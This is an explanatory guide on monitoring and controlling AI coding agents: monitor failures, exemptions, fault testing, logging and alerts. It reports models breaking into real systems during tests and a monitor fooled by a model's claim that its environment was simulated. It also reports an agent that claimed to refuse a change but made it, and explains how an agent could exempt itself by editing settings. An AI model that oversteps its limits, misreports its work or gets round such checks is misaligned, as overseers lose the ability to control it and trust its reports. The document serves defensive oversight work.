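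Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It also tested some of the missing safeguards. The classifiers that come with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents in the July report, and those in Claude Code's auto mode, which review an agent's actions in place of a person, would have blocked two. Three known cases are a small sample, but operators rarely get such direct evidence of the consequences of an exemption.

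The Mythos 5 incident also shows how trust in another component's output can fail. One of the 15 systems was a security company's malware scanner, which installed packages to inspect them. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, and the malicious code took the company's credentials. In a later test, one of Anthropic's monitors missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

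Anthropic had to run a large search to find the incidents because no check had recorded them at the time. It first reviewed about 141,000 test runs, but overlooked a set that also had internet access and contained the fourth incident. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as severe.

An operator can test isolation with much less effort before each run. A short script inside the environment tries to connect to an outside address, and the harness blocks the run if the connection succeeds. The harness should also block the run if the script returns no result, because otherwise the isolation check would itself fail open.

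### Trusting a vetted customer

Vetting a customer can justify exempting it from safeguards that would otherwise block legitimate work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), organisations that evaluate the cyber abilities of the company's models, and some early-access partners, use models with reduced cyber safeguards. This makes these evaluations more accurate and allows defensive security work. A vaccine laboratory could make a similar case for an exemption from a classifier that blocks questions about dangerous viruses.

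Vetting provides evidence about the customer, but not about how the model will behave. The incidents in Anthropic's own tests involved no malicious customer, and the models broke into real systems while trying to solve the exercises they had been given. The same safeguards protect against malicious customers and harmful actions by the model, so an operator that exempts a customer it trusts also removes protection against the model's own mistakes. The customer has to replace that protection.

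Anthropic now asks every partner organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to several practices. By default, tests run in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation. Before testing starts, the partner has the model look for ways out of the environment under close supervision and tells it to stop and report if it succeeds. The partner also confirms that the task can be solved, because an agent that can't complete its task is more likely to look outside its permitted scope.

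The prompt has to state what is in scope and phrase the limits as instructions. If somebody has left the connection open, "You do not have internet access" is false, but "You should not access the internet" is still a valid limit. A monitor given the scope watches the run and ends it if the model goes outside it.

These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic still has to trust its partners to carry out most of them. The conditions also came after the exemption. On 31 August, Anthropic was still developing similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

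A customer exemption should cover specific accounts and one kind of safeguard. A company that tests for software flaws does not need an exemption from biological safeguards. Its agents should also have their own accounts, so that the operator can withdraw an agent's exemption without stopping the company's human researchers.

### Exemptions for emergencies

A "break-glass" account gives a person unusually broad access during an emergency. The name comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass, which anyone can use, though not without being noticed. The account is normally unused. Retrieving its password alerts other people, and afterwards someone reviews what happened and changes the password.

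For the coding agent, an engineer might use such an account to restart the monitor model or to suspend one check during a vital repair. Suspending the monitor for an hour exempts about 4,200 calls. If the engineer suspends it at 5 p.m. on Friday and forgets about it until 9 a.m. on Monday, about 267,000 calls are exempt. The exemption should therefore end automatically, and the engineer can renew it if the repair takes longer. It should also cover only the check that is blocking the repair. The password must be stored where the agent can't read it, because the agent could use a password in a file on the build machine at any time.

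People also create lasting exemptions while dealing with small interruptions. When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves an allow rule that usually applies to every future session in the same repository. The rule has no expiry date and no record of why the user wanted it. Approvals to modify files last only until the session ends, which would be a better default for commands too.

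### Narrowing a request

Microsoft's *Exclusions overview* describes exclusions as a last resort. Before granting one, an operator should check whether a faster monitor or a fix for false alarms would solve the problem.

If the exemption is still necessary, it needs a narrow match, a named owner, a reason and an expiry date. For macOS exclusions, Microsoft recommends recording the submitter, date, application and reason in a central place that only security staff can access. It also recommends an expiry date, unless the software's maker has said that nothing else will fix the problem. That exception seems unwise, because the maker's next version may fix the problem and a yearly review would take only a few minutes.

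A lighter check should remain in place, and the log should record each use of the exemption. Microsoft's macOS antivirus exclusions partly work this way, since files that the scans skip can still trigger alerts from a separate system. The agent must not be able to create or widen the exemption.

Here is an invented request from a developer who wants to exempt tests from the monitor model, with the version that the operator might approve:

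| | Submitted | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Any command beginning `devbox run` | Exactly `devbox run npm test`, in one repository, if the hashes of the test files and project configuration match a version that a person has reviewed |
| Environment | Any machine | An isolated environment with no network connection or production keys |
| Owner | "Build team" | Head of testing |
| Reason | "Slow, too many alerts" | 100 false alarms a day, with examples |
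| Expiry | None | 90 days, or earlier if the test runner's version changes |
| Remaining check | None | Permission rules beforehand, and a cheaper classifier that reviews the results overnight |
| Record | None | Log entry for every exempt call, with the exemption's number |
| Who can change it | Anyone who can edit the repository, including the agent | Two security administrators |
| Calls exempt | 40 per cent | 15 per cent |
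| Monitor's detection | 57 per cent if harm is spread evenly | About 93 per cent if 2 per cent of harmful calls still qualify |

The hash condition provides most of the protection. If the agent has changed a test, the command goes to the monitor model as usual, so the exemption covers only code that a person has seen. This gives up more than half of the original saving, because the agent changes tests often. The overnight classifier runs too late to stop anything, but the isolation limits what a bad test could do before morning.

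### Stopping the agent from exempting itself

If the agent can edit the file that contains its exemptions, none of these limits is secure. Claude Code addresses this with managed settings, which an organisation deploys to its developers' machines. According to Anthropic, they override command-line settings, a user's settings for one project, the project's shared settings and the user's general settings, listed here from highest to lowest precedence. The only exceptions are a few security settings, for which a stricter value at a lower level still applies.

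The same precedence protects hooks. A project file can add hooks but can't remove those in managed settings. Anthropic specifies that the `disableAllHooks` setting doesn't affect managed hooks unless it is also in managed settings. If the organisation installs its monitor as a managed hook, an agent can't turn it off by editing the project's files.

Claude Code combines the permission allow lists from every settings level, so a project file can add rules to the managed list without overriding it. To prevent this, the organisation has to set `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore permission rules at lower levels. This also removes any useful "deny" rules there, so Anthropic advises moving those into managed settings. The organisation should also disable the mode that skips permission prompts, because project files can no longer switch it on but a user's own settings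 still can.

A developer with administrator rights can edit the managed settings file, and so could an agent running under that developer's account. The agent therefore needs an account without those rights. Managed settings also apply only to Claude Code, and a session on Anthropic's servers doesn't read a file on the developer's laptop.

Restricting access to the policy file too tightly can disable the policy. If only the administrator's account can read the file, Claude Code can't load it when an ordinary user starts a session, and the session starts without a policy unless the organisation has supplied one another way. By contrast, a file with invalid JSON stops Claude Code from starting. If Claude Code can't read the managed list of denied actions, it sensibly withholds the managed list of allowed ones too.

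Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* also describes a settings file in a directory that only administrators can write to. With some stated exceptions, users can't override it with their own files, environment variables or command-line arguments. When an organisation manages settings through Anthropic's website, only its Owners can view or edit them, so other administrators can't add an exemption.

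### Withdrawing an exemption

An expiry date works best if the harness enforces it by ignoring the exemption once the date has passed. A reminder email is weaker because its recipient may have left the company. An exemption should also lapse when its owner leaves, unless someone else agrees to take it over.

Withdrawing an exemption suddenly can overload the reviewers. If the test runner's exemption ends and its 100 daily false alarms return, the reviewers' queue goes back to 260 and starts growing again. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend testing an allowlist in a monitoring mode, which logs what the list would have blocked without blocking it. The same method works for removing an exemption. For a week before the expiry date, the monitor model scores the exempt calls without holding any, which gives the operator time to fix the causes of the false alarms or hire another reviewer.

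If someone has stolen a customer's access key or compromised a trusted updater, the operator should withdraw the exemption immediately and accept the longer queue. The change may not reach every agent at once. Claude Code applies most changes to running sessions, some of them on a schedule, but a session left open for weeks can lag behind. The operator should restart such sessions and delete any stored verdicts that relied on the exemption. The operator should also review the calls that the exemption let through since the key or updater may have been compromised, which can be long before anyone noticed.

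## Testing the failure and exemption logic

An operator can set the harness to hold calls when the monitor model is down, or set an exemption to expire after 90 days, but these settings don't guarantee that the harness will behave as intended. To test them, someone has to take the monitor model down or let the exemption lapse, then check how the harness handles the next call.

### Why error paths deserve the effort

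*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) studied 198 randomly chosen, user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access. In 92 per cent of these catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that didn't have to be fatal, then handled it wrongly. Mishandled errors played a part in only 25 per cent of the other failures.

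Trivial mistakes in error handling accounted for 35 per cent of the catastrophic failures. In a quarter of the failures, the code ignored the error or only logged it. HBase, a database, once removed its record of part of a table, failed to create the replacements, logged the error and carried on, which lost the data. Other handlers shut down the whole system over a minor error, or contained a "TODO" note where the code should have been. In another 23 per cent of the failures, the handler was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the fault. Simple testing could therefore have caught 58 per cent, or about 28 of the 48.

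These were data systems, not oversight pipelines, and the sample included only failures somebody had reported. A check that fails open interrupts nobody's work, so users would rarely report one. The study can't show how often checks fail open, but it is good evidence that error-handling code gets too little testing. It also suggests the tests can be simple. Unit tests, which each exercise one small part of a program, could reproduce 77 per cent of the 198 failures, and 98 per cent needed no more than three machines.

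Yuan and colleagues suggest working backward from each piece of error-handling code to what would trigger it, which they think could be more effective than injecting errors at random. For the policy enforcer in Gemini CLI, this would mean one test for each of its six return paths, and five of those tests would have ended in automatic approval.

### Running an authorised test

The tester starts with a written scope, signed by whoever is responsible for the agent. It lists the machines and accounts covered, the faults to introduce, the dates, the stop conditions, and a person other than the tester who can end the test. For the coding agent, the test ends if an action affects anything outside the test environment, if a developer's real work is interrupted, or if the tester can't undo a fault.

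Next, the tester copies the real configuration, with the same harness version, settings files, environment variables, operating system and account permissions, because small differences can reverse a result. For example, how DefenseClaw handles unusable answers can depend on an environment variable that appears in no configuration file. The tester changes only the access keys, so that they open nothing but dummy data, and confirms that the environment is isolated.

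The test then needs a marker action, a harmless action that the policy must deny. To test the policy script, the tester can put an empty library called `marker-017` on a test package server. The permission rules allow installs from that server, but the library isn't on the script's list, so the script should refuse it. Each attempt uses a new number so the tester can easily match log entries to attempts. The tester also needs a control action that the policy allows, such as installing a listed library. Without one, a harness that had stopped working altogether would pass every test.

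A real monitor model's score can vary from run to run, so most tests of the harness should use a stand-in program that returns a fixed score, an empty reply or no reply. The tester should still make a few calls to the real model to check the connection.

With everything in place, the tester follows the same sequence for each fault:

1. With nothing broken, send the marker and the control. The check should refuse the marker, and the control should run.
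2. Introduce one fault and confirm that it occurred.
3. Send both actions again and record what happens.
4. Remove the fault and repeat the first step, to confirm that the check has recovered.

Introducing one fault at a time makes it clear which fault caused a result. The tester can then combine faults that would occur together in practice, such as the loss of two checks that share a server. Each fault should start where a real one would, since a test of only Gemini CLI's later guards would have missed the enforcer's automatic approvals.

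Testers need to confirm that the fault occurred, because a planned fault may never be triggered. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injected faults into the tools of language-model agents. Two kinds of fault were triggered only when the agent called a particular tool, and they occurred in 71 and 74 per cent of their trials. The study excluded every trial in which no fault occurred, leaving 1,694 of 1,920. Otherwise, agents would have been counted as handling faults they never encountered. When testing a harness, the tester can largely avoid this problem by sending it prepared tool calls instead of relying on a model to make them.

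### Comparing the verdict with the effect

For each action, the tester compares three things: the verdict expected, the verdict recorded, and what actually happened. Evidence of the effect should come from something the harness doesn't control, such as the package server's download log and a list of files on the build machine. For the marker library, with nothing broken, the combinations mean roughly this:

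| Recorded verdict | Library installed? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Script denied it | No | Pass |
| Script denied it | Yes | The harness ignored the denial, or the policy was only being logged |
| Another check denied it | No | No evidence about the script |
| Script allowed it | Yes | The rule is wrong, or an error became an approval |
| None | Yes | The call bypassed the script, or the script failed open |
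| None | No | Something stopped the call without leaving a record |

The last row does not count as a pass, because testers who don't know what stopped the call can't tell whether it will stop the next one.

A policy engine can give the correct verdict even when the request it receives is incomplete. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested Oathpost, Shaw's own system, which applies one policy to an agent's actions at four positions. In one set of tests, Shaw removed a call's arguments before the policy engine received them. The decision didn't change in 97 of 217 cases, and in those cases the only way to notice the missing arguments was to compare the request the engine received with the one the agent had sent. Similarly, if the coding agent's harness dropped the version number from each install request, the script might still give the right answer for most libraries,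 but a later rule against one vulnerable version would never match. The tester should therefore log and compare the request as well as the verdict.

The expected verdict has to come from a person who knows what the policy is for, because copying it from an earlier run would make any existing mistake the standard. Oathpost evaluates each request with two policy engines and gives no decision if they report different failed rules. But when Shaw altered code that both engines relied on, five of the changes made both return the same wrong answer, and only expectations written into the test cases revealed these errors.

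### The test grid

The next table applies this to the coding agent's three automated checks, with a library install as the test action. The operator has decided that if a check gives no valid answer, the harness should retry and then queue the install. In the table, "queued" means the library isn't installed, the call waits, and the log records "no verdict" with the cause.

| Fault | Permission rules | Policy script | Monitor model |
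|---|---|---|---|
| None | Marker matches a "deny" pattern: refused | Marker isn't on the list: refused | Stand-in returns 90: held for a reviewer |
| Missing | Rules file removed: nothing runs without approval | Script moved: queued | Server switched off: queued |
| Error | Invalid rules file: session doesn't start | Script exits with code 1: queued | Server returns an error: queued |
| Too slow | Not applicable, since the rules have no time limit | Script runs past its limit: queued, and a late "allow" has no effect | Stand-in replies late: queued, and a late score has no effect |
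| Empty answer | Empty rules file: nothing runs without approval | Script exits with code 0 and prints nothing: queued | Empty reply: queued, not treated as a score of 0 |
| Unusable answer | A rule reads "alow": session doesn't start | Script prints "maybe": queued | Reply is "looks fine" or 170: queued |

The grid contains 14 faults. Sending the marker and the control before, during and after each fault takes up to 84 calls, so the process is worth automating. During a fault that leads to queuing, the control should be queued too, because the check hasn't approved it.

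A product's documented behaviour may make a test impossible to pass. If the policy script runs as a Claude Code hook, the empty-answer test will fail even with `onFailure` set to "block", because Claude Code doesn't treat an empty answer from a hook as a failure. The operator would need a small wrapper that converts an empty answer into a refusal.

Other actions need their own pass criteria, based on what the operator decided for each one. For example, if the operator chose to allow reads of repository files during an outage, a harness that blocked them would fail the test, even though it failed closed.

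### A small test in Claude Code

Anthropic's documentation includes a test of the "missing" row that takes a few minutes. The tester sets up a hook that runs a script called `check-command.js` before each shell command and sets `onFailure` to "block", but doesn't create the script. The tester then asks Claude to run `ls`, a harmless command that lists files. According to Anthropic, Claude Code should block the command with an error that includes `failed; blocking because onFailure is "block"`. Without the setting, `ls` runs even though the script is missing.

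The harmless command makes this a better test than a dangerous one would. If the tester asked Claude to delete a folder, a permission rule might block the command or the model might refuse, and the test would seem to pass even though the hook had failed open. Since `ls` normally runs, the failed hook is much more likely to be the cause if it is blocked.

A tester can tell from the wording of the error whether `onFailure` blocked the command. On Windows without Git Bash, a missing script can block a command even if `onFailure` isn't set, so a tester who saw only that `ls` didn't run could approve a configuration that fails open on other machines.

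The tester should then create the script and confirm that `ls` runs. Anthropic also suggests making a policy check exit with code 2, which means "block", and confirming that the call stops. For a timeout, the error should contain "timed out" instead of "failed". Each test covers a different cell of the grid, and passing one is weak evidence that the others will pass.

### Testing an exemption at its edges

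An exemption can fail by covering too many actions or by lasting too long. For each of its conditions, the tester should try one action that just meets the condition and one that just misses it, keeping everything else the same. A wrong result can then be traced to that condition.

For the approved version of the test runner's exemption, the pairs could be:

| Condition | Just inside: exemption applies | Just outside: monitor model evaluates the call |
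|---|---|---|
| Command | Exactly `devbox run npm test` | The same command with one extra argument |
| Repository | The named repository | A copy under another name |
| Reviewed files | All hashes match | One test file has an extra space |
| Environment | No network connection | Network connection to a dummy server |
| Test runner | Reviewed version | Next minor version |
| Expiry | One minute before | One minute after |

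The monitor model doesn't have to block an action just outside the exemption. The extra space is harmless, so the monitor will probably approve the call, but the tester needs a log entry showing that the monitor evaluated it. For an action just inside the exemption, the log should show the exemption's number and the result of the lighter check that remains. A separate test should confirm that the agent's own account can't edit the exemption.

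Numerical limits should also be tested at the boundary. The harness runs a call if the monitor's score is below 70, so the stand-in for the monitor should return 69 and then 70. The call scored 69 should run, and the call scored 70 should wait for a reviewer. A test that used only scores of 10 and 90 would miss the mistake if a programmer had written "70 or below".

Expiry dates need extra testing because the code that enforces them may not run until months after it is written. The tester can create an exemption that lasts two minutes, or move the test machine's clock forward. The tester should keep one session open while the exemption expires, because a harness that reads its settings only at start-up would keep applying the old rule. The tester should also repeat a call that the exemption allowed earlier, in case the harness has stored the result.

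People tend to choose ordinary examples, so it helps to generate some test cases automatically. Shaw added 1,360 cases with unusual or extreme values to a set of 186, and a few showed that one of the four positions sometimes did not call the policy engine.

### Changing rules to test the tests

A set of tests can pass because the rules are right or because the tests are too weak to catch errors in them. Mutation testing distinguishes the two cases. The tester creates a mutant, which is a copy of the rules with one small change, and reruns all the tests. If they still pass, no test covers whatever changed.

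*Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) lists changes suited to access rules, such as turning a prohibition into a permission, replacing the role or context a rule applies to, and adding a rule for a case that only the default had covered. For the coding agent, a tester might replace "deny" with "allow" in one pattern, remove the hash condition from the test runner's exemption, extend that exemption by a year, or raise the monitor's threshold from 70 to 80.

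*A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) lists rule coverage and the mutant-killing ratio among its measures of test quality. Rule coverage is the percentage of rules that the tests involve, and the mutant-killing ratio is the percentage of mutants (copies of the policy with a deliberate fault) that the tests detect. High rule coverage is easier to achieve. Suppose a test sends a forbidden command that matches two "deny" patterns. The test involves both rules, but if somebody deletes either one, the other still blocks the command and the test passes.

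Suppose the tester creates 40 mutants and the tests detect 34, or 85 per cent. Two of the six survivors may not change the system's behaviour, for example because they only duplicate a rule. Each of the other four indicates a missing test. For an exemption, the most useful survivors are those that broaden it, because nobody will complain about the extra breadth in normal use.

Shaw mutated the code that evaluates policies instead of the policies. Of the mutants that loaded, 25 per cent survived the full set of more than 1,500 test cases. Some of these survivors probably behave exactly like the original code, so the figure is an upper limit on what the tests missed. Still, the result suggests that a large number of tests is weak evidence of their quality.

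### Checking every possible request

Boundary tests try a few requests near each limit. If the rules are written in a suitable language, software can instead analyze how they handle every possible request.

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, uses to check access policies. An operator writes a second policy, the boundary, that describes the most the real policy should allow. Zelkova translates both into logical formulas and looks for a request r such that

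allowed(r) and not intended(r)

If no such request exists, the policy stays within the boundary. If one does, Zelkova gives a counterexample.

In one example from the paper, a university course stores an exam and its answers online. Students should be able to read only the exam, and teaching assistants should be able to read both. One policy lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. A test with a student's account and an assistant's account would show the correct access to both files. But the policy also lets people outside the course read the answers, because they aren't students. Zelkova finds this error because it checks every possible user. It answered 99 per cent of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run it every time a policy changes.

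AWS has since built a similar tool for Cedar, a language for access rules. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, the tool compares two versions of a policy and reports whether the new one is equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable (each version allows something the other doesn't). AWS has proved in Lean that the tool's translation of policies into formulas is correct.

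This is particularly useful for exemptions, because a change that looks stricter can allow more. In an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an agent may give a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products. Somebody changes the exception so that it applies only if the order also exceeds 200 items. The added condition narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. Cedar Analysis labels the new version "More permissive".

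For the coding agent, an operator could set a boundary that limits all exemptions combined to the listed commands, only in isolated environments and never with a production key. The tool could then check each proposed exemption against this boundary before anyone approves it, and any counterexample it finds can also be used as a boundary test.

The proof covers only the rules, not whether every call reaches the policy engine or what the harness does when the engine is down. The information in a request may also be wrong. In AWS's discount example, the customer's status comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the model supplies the order quantity. The tool can't analyse a forty-line script unless somebody rewrites it in Cedar. A proof that only `devbox run npm test` is exempt doesn't show that the tests are harmless, and if the boundary itself is too generous, a bad exemption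 can fall within it and pass. Policy analysis can replace many boundary tests, but none of the fault tests in the grid.

### How test results mislead

The test should use an account with the agent's exact permissions and exemptions. Security staff often run such tests, and their accounts may be exempt from the monitor model. If a tester uses an exempt account, the marker goes through and the monitor seems to have failed. If the account has fewer permissions than the agent, the operating system refuses the marker and the tester wrongly credits the monitor. The log should therefore show which check refused the call.

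According to AWS's documentation, a policy engine can run in `ENFORCE` mode or in `LOG_ONLY` mode, which records decisions without carrying them out. If the test copy is in `LOG_ONLY` mode, its log will show a correct denial for every marker even though they all ran. Oathpost has a similar mode. Even in its enforcing mode, Oathpost by default lets a call proceed with an alert when no decision is available, so a tester who sees "enforce" in the settings can't assume that the system fails closed.

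Toyoda and colleagues prevent false failures by testing readiness before each guardscope measurement, but a live agent may start work before its checks are ready. In Claude Code, a hook can call a tool on a separate server. If that server hasn't connected when an agent's tool call triggers the hook, Claude Code waits for a limited time, then records an error and lets the call continue. When a session first launches, Claude Code skips start-up hooks of this kind altogether. The tester should therefore run the grid once the checks are ready, then start a new session and send a marker as soon as the session will accept one. This extra test is probably worthwhile, because starting a service was among the triggers in 58 per cent of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied.

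*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how often agents damage records in simulated business systems. The underlying benchmark checks the result of each run with database queries called verifiers. Khurdi found that the software would silently drop a verifier if its settings contained a mistyped server name, which could turn a failure into a pass. None of the 76 verifiers had this mistake, but Khurdi added a guard that checks for it.

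Three more guards deal with similar gaps. The first requires exactly the planned number of runs. The second raises an error if a run's results are empty, because the software would otherwise label the run a harmless stall. The third requires the agent to have at least one tool, because an agent whose tools failed to load does no damage and looks safe. Khurdi's software gives no verdict if it has no copy of the database from the end of the run. For the coding agent's grid, a missing result should likewise count as "not tested". Shaw's test suite reports a whole run as `INCOMPLETE` if it couldn't measure a position, unless the tester has explicitly excused that position.

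A verifier can miss damage if it checks too little. In one of Khurdi's tasks, an agent had to leave a change request alone until a board approved it. The benchmark's verifiers checked only two fields. Three of the models caused damage in a total of 20 runs, and in 18 of those they altered other fields, so the verifiers recorded a success. The agent's own account can also be wrong. In 12 of 16 runs, one model said it had refused the change but made it anyway. After a marker test, the tester should compare the whole test machine with its earlier state instead of looking only for the marker library.

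Replaying a fixed tool call usually gives the same result, but a test in which a model chooses its actions may not, so a single clean run can miss a problem. Across 13 combinations of model and task that sometimes caused damage, Khurdi calculated that one run would miss the problem 80 per cent of the time. For a model that caused damage in 5 of 32 runs, it takes 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5 per cent, since (27/32)¹⁸ ≈ 0.047. Automatic retries make failures even easier to miss. The benchmark repeated a run up to five times after an error and kept the last attempt, until Khurdi switched this off. A test program that reruns failures until they pass would hide a check that fails open only occasionally.

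A tester can catch several of these problems by including a test that has to fail. Each of Khurdi's tasks comes with a scripted run that does damage, and the software must label it as damage. For the coding agent, the tester can set the copy to fail open and run the grid again. If the grid still shows every install as queued, the tests are faulty.

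## Keeping watch after deployment and showing that the checks ran

Fault tests show how a copy of the system behaved on the day of the test. A month later, the coding agent may have a new tool, a newer harness and three more exemptions, so its operators need evidence from the live system that the checks still run. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as how well people can work out a system's behaviour, and judge whether it is what they wanted, from the available evidence, including the system's actions and outputs. Most of the evidence about the checks has to come from a log.

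### Four states in the log

Some logs record only denials and alerts, so they don't show whether the monitor evaluated a call that has no entry. On the day when the monitor model evaluated 73,000 calls, such a log would have had no entry for nearly all of them, and none for the 24,500 exempt calls, the 100 that timed out or the 400 that bypassed the monitor through a new tool.

If a call marked "checked and allowed" turns out to be harmful, the check gave the wrong result and needs improving. If the harmful call was marked "exempt", someone should review the exemption. When a call is marked "check failed", an engineer has to repair the check and, if the harness failed open, review what ran in the meantime. If a call has no record, its route may have no check.

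A check can't log a call it never received, so a missing record shows up only when the check's log is compared with another list of what happened. The harness can supply part of that list by numbering each call when the model proposes it, before any check runs. A query can then find every numbered call that has no entry from the monitor model. Actions that never pass through the harness, such as a library's setup code opening a connection, still need to be recorded outside it.

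The state belongs to a call and a check together. One install can be "checked and allowed" by the permission rules and exempt from the monitor model, so each check needs its own entry:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Call number and time | 58,214, at 14:03:22 |
| Agent, account and task | Coding agent, build account, "fix failing test" |
| Action | Tool name and full arguments |
| Check and its version | Monitor model, version 12 |
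| State | Check failed |
| Detail | No reply within 10 seconds (otherwise the verdict and score, or the exemption's number) |
| What the check received | Link to a stored copy of the call and transcript |
| Settings in force | Hash of the configuration |
| What the harness did | Queued the call, then ran it at 14:05:10 after a successful retry |

The last field separates a check that failed open from one that failed closed. The hash helps an investigator find the day on which a gap opened. The stored copy takes up the most space, but nobody can repeat a check without it. It also shows whether the monitor model received everything it was supposed to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that operators typically have one AI agent review another's actions and the reasoning text in which the other agent plans them. If an update drops the reasoning from the monitor's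 input, every entry will still read "checked and allowed", but the stored copy will show that the reasoning is missing.

The log should be on a machine where the agent's account can add entries but can't change or delete them. Stored transcripts will contain passwords and customer data, so few people should have access to them. The operator also has to decide what happens when the log is unavailable. For releases and customer records, the harness should probably block the action until it can write an entry, because otherwise a log outage would hide any other failure that happened at the same time.

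### Alerts on failures and exemptions

The monitor model normally times out about four times an hour. If timeouts are independent, 15 or more will occur in an hour by chance only about once every three or four years, so 15 is a reasonable threshold for waking the on-call engineer. A complete outage would reach it in about half a minute. Real timeouts come in clusters, so the operator will get more false alarms and may have to raise the threshold.

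A failure alert won't fire if the check receives no calls. If someone mistypes the pattern that attaches a hook to a tool, the hook never runs, and its failure count falls to zero. The operator therefore needs a second alert for too little activity. The monitor model usually evaluates about 3,000 calls an hour, so five minutes without an evaluation while the agent is working should trigger this alert. Rare but damaging actions need their own counts, because a failure on all 200 of a day's releases would hardly change the total.

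Operators should track the share of calls that use each exemption. If use of the read-only exemption rises from 25 to 35 per cent of calls in a week, developers may have asked for more research, or the agent may have found that commands in this form never get held up. Finding out requires someone to read a sample of the additional calls. The first use of an exemption after months of disuse should also trigger an alert, as should any use by a new account.

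The alerts can fail too, especially if they run on the same server as the monitor model. A common remedy is to have the alerting system send a signal every minute to a small service hosted elsewhere, which calls the engineer if the signal stops.

### Scheduled actions that must be denied

In the live system, a scheduled job tries once an hour to install the marker library from the fault tests through the harness, and alerts an engineer if the installation succeeds. A script that has stopped working altogether therefore goes unnoticed for at most an hour, or about 4,200 calls of all kinds.

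Markers are much worse at finding occasional failures. If a check fails at random on one call in 1,000, an hourly marker will hit the fault about once every 42 days. Each marker also tests only the route it takes, so the edit tool, the database tool and the helper agents need their own markers.

People tend to make special arrangements for markers. A reviewer tired of dismissing them may ask for a rule that recognises a marker's name and refuses it automatically, after which the marker tests only that rule. It is better to vary the names and have the job cancel its own review requests after recording the result. The operator should leave markers out of the coverage figure.

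### Comparing records and reviewing changes

Once a day, another job can compare the checks' entries with records that the harness doesn't control, to find actions that bypassed the checks. Suppose the company's package server lists 1,240 downloads by the build machine, and the policy script's entries account for 1,236. Two of the four missing downloads happened just before midnight, and their entries are in the next day's log. An engineer installed the third by hand. The fourth is a real gap, because a library's setup code downloaded a second library without going through the policy script.

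The job should also report mismatches in the other direction. An entry for an approved install with no download may only mean that the machine already had a copy, but a download after a denial means that the harness did not enforce its own check.

Configuration changes need a separate routine. Every hour, a program can compare the settings in force with the last version a person approved. It should read the current settings from the running harness as well as from the files, because environment variables can override the files. New tools and software updates count as changes even if no setting is different.

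A weekly list of exemptions should be short enough for someone to read. It can show which exemptions expire within 30 days, how often the agent used each one, and whether each exemption's owner still works at the organization. An exemption that hasn't been used in three months can usually be removed. If the log shows that an exemption was used after it expired, the harness isn't enforcing expiry dates, and this should be fixed the same day.

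### How much a clean sample proves

Some comparisons need a person, for example when no call number connects a database change to the agent's request. The operator may then check a random sample. Suppose an analyst picks 3,000 of the agent's actions at random and finds that none went unchecked. If the true share of unchecked actions is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

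p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

At 100,000 calls a day, the sample is therefore compatible with up to 100 unchecked calls a day. When a sample of n actions contains no unchecked ones, the upper bound on the unchecked share is roughly 3 ÷ n. If the analyst had found one unchecked action, the bound would have been about 4.7 ÷ n, or 158 calls a day.

Even a large sample can miss a rare route. Suppose that 10 of the 200 releases each day bypass the monitor model. The sample contains 3 per cent of all calls, so the chance that it misses all ten is 0.97¹⁰, or 74 per cent. After a week, the chance that the analyst has seen none of the bypasses is still 12 per cent. Checking all 200 releases each day takes far less work than sampling 3,000 calls, and would find the problem on the first day.

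Combining 30 days of samples lowers the bound to about three calls a day, but only if the share of unchecked calls stayed the same throughout. A gap that opened yesterday would barely affect the combined sample.

The choice of which list to sample from matters more than the arithmetic. If the analyst samples from the monitor model's own log, every sampled action will have an entry, so the sample will show no bypasses however many calls skipped the monitor. A sample from the harness's numbered calls can reveal those bypasses, but it leaves out what the programs started by the calls did afterwards. The best list is the independent record of effects, and the bound then applies to those effects rather than to tool calls.

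### What to do when a gap turns up

On 20 November, the daily comparison shows changes to customer records with no matching entries from the monitor model, because the new database tool has been bypassing it. Someone should first suspend the automatic deletion of logs and transcripts, which would usually remove the oldest evidence next.

The investigator then sets the bounds of the period. It should start at the last moment with evidence that the check worked on that route, such as a logged decision or a refused marker, because people's memories of when a problem began are unreliable. No such evidence exists for the database tool, so its period starts with its first call, early on 3 November.

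The operator should close the gap without waiting for the investigation. It can disable the tool until the harness sends the tool's calls to the monitor model, but the gap counts as closed only when the monitor has stopped a marker on that route. If that happens late on 20 November, the gap will have lasted 18 days and let through about 7,200 calls. The operator should also search more than once for other tools added in the same way, since a first search can miss some, as Anthropic's did.

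Next, the monitor model reviews the stored calls, without the harness running them again. The current version is best for finding harm. If the version from early November is still available, running it too would show whether the missing check would have helped. These verdicts need their own dates and a label such as "checked later". They don't raise the coverage figure for November, since nothing could have stopped the calls at the time.

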